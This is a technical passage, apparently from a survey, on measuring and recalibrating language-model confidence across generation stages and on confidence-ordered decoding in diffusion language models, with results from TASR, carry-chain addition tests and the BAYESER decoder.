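1. Fix the stages in advance, such as every 1,000 tokens or every retrieval round. Count them from the start, because nobody knows during a run how long it will last. Turn off any rule that ends runs early, since it would influence which outputs reach the later stages.
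2. At each stage, log the confidence, the current answer, whether that answer is right, and whether the final answer is right.
3. For each stage, report the number of outputs, accuracy, mean confidence minus accuracy, ECE, the reliability and resolution terms of the Brier score, and AUROC. Then repeat the calculation on only those outputs that reached every stage.
4. Calculate the margins of error by resampling whole outputs, each with all its readings, because readings from one output aren't independent. Refit any recalibration map in every resample. For the recalibrated scores in the HotpotQA test, refitting widened the 95% interval for ECE from 0.018–0.076 to 0.017–0.133.
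5. Compare each ECE with the value that a perfectly calibrated score could get by chance. In simulations by Khan and Misri, chance alone could produce an ECE of about 0.20 in a group of 25 questions, but only about 0.05 in a group of 681.
6. Fit a separate recalibration map for each stage and test it on new outputs.
7. Repeat the check whenever the task, the model or the prompt changes.

A prediction from the step number alone is also a useful baseline for the model's stated confidence. On HotpotQA, this baseline had a much lower ECE than stated confidence (0.046 against 0.125) and ranked nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.562 against 0.591. These AUROC figures pool all steps, so they don't show whether the ranking improved at later steps.

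The evidence on how often to recheck is mixed. Khan and Misri recalibrated 33 versions of Laya, and calibration improved for 31 of them when the test questions came from the same sets as the labelled ones. On a set they had left out of the fitting, it improved for only 21. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared three post-training methods for reasoning models and found distinct shifts in confidence, so a new model version probably needs a new check even if the task stays the same.

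### Separate maps and the labels they need

In *TASR*, Kieback, Amadasun and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate map for each retrieval round. The models answered questions after reading one passage, then two, and so on up to five, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 each time. When Qwen3.6-27B gave the top rating, it was right 44.2% of the time after one passage and 64.3% after five, a difference that a single map for all rounds would average out.

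The top rating was also nearly useless for deciding when to stop, because the model gave it 96.5% of the time. Kieback and colleagues instead used the difference in log-probability between the two most likely first tokens of the answer. For each round, they fitted an isotonic map from this difference to the chance that the answer is right, using 100 labelled questions. The system stops when the model repeats its previous answer and the estimated chance is above 0.25.

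This rule scored an average of 57.4 on a 100-point measure of word overlap with the correct answer, across three models and two sets of questions, using 3.13 passages per question. Always reading three passages scored 54.0, and always reading five scored 60.5. The maps also carried over to other question sets and search methods, with no statistically significant loss compared with always reading three passages. This is more encouraging than Laya's result.

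In a separate comparison, maps for each round had a slightly worse Brier score than a single map (0.195 against 0.192) but led to better stopping decisions (59.0 against 57.9 on the overlap measure). Kieback and colleagues explain that the Brier score averages errors over the whole range of confidence, whereas a stopping rule depends on accuracy near its threshold. A team using confidence for one decision should therefore test the maps on that decision. In Chhikara's example, the map fitted before retrieval, which overcorrected later answers, raised Mistral's average number of retrievals per question from 0.12 to 2.56 without improving its overall accuracy.

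The number of labels depends on how flexible the map is. Khan and Misri measured how many each group needed before the calibration error came close to its lowest level:

| Method | Labelled examples per group |
|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | about 10 |
| Platt scaling | about 20 |
| Accuracy of each confidence range | about 40 |
| Isotonic regression | about 80 |

A system with six stages would need six times as many labelled readings, though one output can supply a reading at every stage.

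Temperature scaling needs the fewest labels, but it can't move a score from above 0.5 to below it, which limited it on LLaDA's math answers. Isotonic regression can make that correction, but *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), a study of models that judge other models' answers, found that it overfits when the scores take only a few different values. Saturated late confidence is often limited to a few values, especially when the model states it in words or round numbers. The study recommends Platt scaling when labels are scarce, and that seems a sensible default here too.

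Theoretical guarantees require far more data. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) analyses a model that decides at each step whether to hand a task to a stronger one. It proves a limit on how much worse these decisions can be when the meaning of the model's signals has to be learned from labelled runs. The limit shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many. If there are ten signal levels and each makes up at least 5% of the observations for each outcome, the guarantee requires more than about 5,300 observations of each outcome to hold with 95% certainty. Each token counts as an observation, which makes that number easier to reach, but the proof assumes independent observations, and tokens from the same output usually aren't independent.

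### When the decoder acts on confidence

In the uses above, a bad confidence score leads to a bad decision about a finished or partial output. In a diffusion language model, a bad score can also change the output itself, because the usual decoder fills the most confident positions first and every token it fills becomes context for the rest. If an early token is wrong, the model may fill later positions with tokens that fit the error.

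The decoder in *CAI-DLLM* (2026) relies even more on early confidence, using each token's confidence at the first step to decide how many steps to spend on it. Tokens that started above 0.50 nearly always settled within five steps, while those below 0.25 kept changing for 30 steps or more. First-step confidence is therefore a good guide to when a token will stop changing, but a weaker guide to whether it is right, since even the tokens that settled immediately in Lu's Wikipedia experiment were right only 63% of the time.

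In *The Confidence Shortcut*, Kim and No (2026) tested confidence-ordered decoding on 32-digit addition, where the best order is known. In 2,345 + 1,657, the two middle columns each add up to 9, so the 1 carried from the last column passes through both and makes the first digit 4. If the second number is 1,653, nothing is carried and the first digit is 3. Getting the first digit right therefore depends on whether the last column, three places away, produces a carry.

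With random digits, a column adds up to 9 one time in ten. A model that looks just three columns back would therefore miss the source of the carry for about one digit in a thousand. Its confidence could be well calibrated on ordinary additions and still be far too high on the rare ones with long chains of carries.

For each chain length, Kim and No had LLaDA-8B fill in the digits of 200 additions in three different orders. The model chose every digit itself, and only the order changed.

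| Order | Ordinary additions | Chain of 4 | Chain of 8 | Chain of 20 | Chain of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident first | 99.5% | 95.5% | 87.0% | 97.5% | 91.5% |
| Right to left | 100% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Random | 95.0% | 87.0% | 56.0% | 53.0% | 48.5% |

With chains of 28, LLaDA got all 200 sums right when it worked from right to left, but only 183 when it filled the most confident digits first. In 15 of the 17 failures, it got the digit at the far end of the chain wrong. It gave these wrong digits a mean probability of 0.96 and filled them in while about half of the chain was still masked. Filling the most confident digits first still worked much better than filling them in random order.

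Training a model to follow its own confidence made this worse. Kim and No trained small models from scratch, some on randomly masked answers and some with PUMA, a method that shows the model partial answers filled in order of confidence. On chains of at least 28, the model trained with random masks got 99.2% of sums right when it filled in the most confident digits first, and the PUMA model got 90.8%. Both got every sum right working from right to left.

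In about a third of cases, the PUMA model filled in the digit at the far end before any digit of the chain. All 751 of these early predictions matched a guess based only on that digit's own column. The guess was right 441 times and wrong 310 times. Methods that mask doubtful digits and fill them again did not reliably fix the errors. The one that nearly did had to run the model 33 times to choose each correction.

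Filling the most confident positions first works well on other tasks. On hard Sudoku puzzles, a model trained with random masks filled 62.9% of blank cells correctly this way, compared with 56.5% in random order and about 58% in orders taken from a Sudoku solver. In mazes, following a known solution method did better than filling by confidence when the path had very long corridors (100% against 93.0%), but worse in several groups of mazes with shorter corridors. Confidence gives a good order only when the positions that look easy can be solved first.

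### Less variety between attempts

Choosing by confidence also makes repeated attempts more alike. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* that it improves single attempts compared with random order, but the chance of getting at least one right answer levels off sooner as attempts increase.

They also proved a limit on variety. Suppose a decoder fills a position only if its most likely token has a probability of at least $1-\delta$, and let $V$ be the size of the vocabulary. The effective number of choices per token, $B$, then satisfies

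$$\ln B \le -\delta\ln\delta - (1-\delta)\ln(1-\delta) + \delta\ln(V-1)$$

For a vocabulary of 50,000 and a threshold of 0.95, $B$ is at most 2.1 choices per token. Fang and colleagues say this explains why extra attempts help so little, but the limit still allows about $10^{32}$ different texts of 100 tokens. The real variety must be far lower for extra attempts to help so little. Many decoders also fill the most confident position when none reaches the threshold, and the limit doesn't cover those steps. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

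Their alternative assesses how promising the possible continuations are before choosing a token. The diffusion model WeDLM-8B solved 54.0% of MATH-500 problems per attempt with this method, compared with 52.8% with the usual confidence rule.

A loss of variety could also make agreement among extra samples less useful if the decoder leads them all to the same early mistake.

### Bayesian reordering

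*Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* introduces a decoder called BAYESER, which tries to get better confidence before acting on it. It creates ten slightly different versions of the model by adding random changes to weights in the last layers. Training data determine how large some of these changes can be. At each masked position, BAYESER averages the token probabilities $p_s(v)$ from the $S$ versions and calculates the entropy of the average:

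$$\bar{p}(v) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p_s(v), \qquad H = -\sum_v \bar{p}(v)\ln\bar{p}(v)$$

It then fills the positions with the lowest entropy, using the most probable token in the average. If half of the versions give one token a probability of 0.95 and the other half give a different token 0.95, both tokens average about 0.5. The position then has high entropy and is filled later, even though each version was confident.

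The main tests used Dream-7B. Each cell below gives the result for the usual confidence threshold, then for ordering by the unchanged model's entropy, and then for BAYESER, with the settings that gave it the best calibration:

| Task | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (code) | 57.6 → 57.0 → 56.7 | 0.292 → 0.290 → 0.163 | 0.319 → 0.312 → 0.256 |
| HumanEval (code) | 54.9 → 57.3 → 55.1 | 0.309 → 0.273 → 0.202 | 0.333 → 0.318 → 0.278 |
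| GSM8K | 76.2 → 78.2 → 76.9 | 0.100 → 0.071 → 0.065 | 0.175 → 0.164 → 0.170 |
| MATH-500 | 42.4 → 40.0 → 43.5 | 0.455 → 0.463 → 0.427 | 0.453 → 0.458 → 0.432 |
| Sudoku | 97.6 → 97.6 → 97.4 | 0.031 → 0.030 → 0.030 | 0.022 → 0.023 → 0.024 |
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 18.9 → 23.9 → 27.8 | 0.665 → 0.601 → 0.257 | 0.586 → 0.532 → 0.228 |

BAYESER had a lower ECE than the confidence threshold on all six tasks and a better Brier score on five. On MBPP, the calibration gain came mostly from the averaging, since changing only the order left ECE almost the same. If the model was overconfident throughout, BAYESER lowered its mean confidence on MBPP from about 0.87 to 0.73, while accuracy hardly changed. On GSM8K, ordering by the unchanged model's entropy accounted for most of the ECE improvement and had the best Brier score.

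On four of the six tasks, BAYESER's Brier score was still worse than if every answer had been given a confidence equal to the average accuracy. On MBPP, for example, that constant would score 0.245. The experiments didn't compare BAYESER with ordinary recalibration of the usual decoder's scores, which might lower ECE as much with almost no computation. They also didn't measure AUROC, so it is unclear whether averaging makes confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

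The results for LLaDA-8B were weaker. ECE fell on both code tasks, fell only from 0.175 to 0.167 on GSM8K, and rose slightly on the other three tasks. Accuracy on Countdown dropped from 35.1% to 28.8%.

BAYESER is also slower. On HumanEval, Dream took 13.4 minutes with the usual decoder, 17 to 22 minutes when BAYESER varied one layer, and 29 to 53 minutes when it varied four. Varying more layers did not consistently improve the results.
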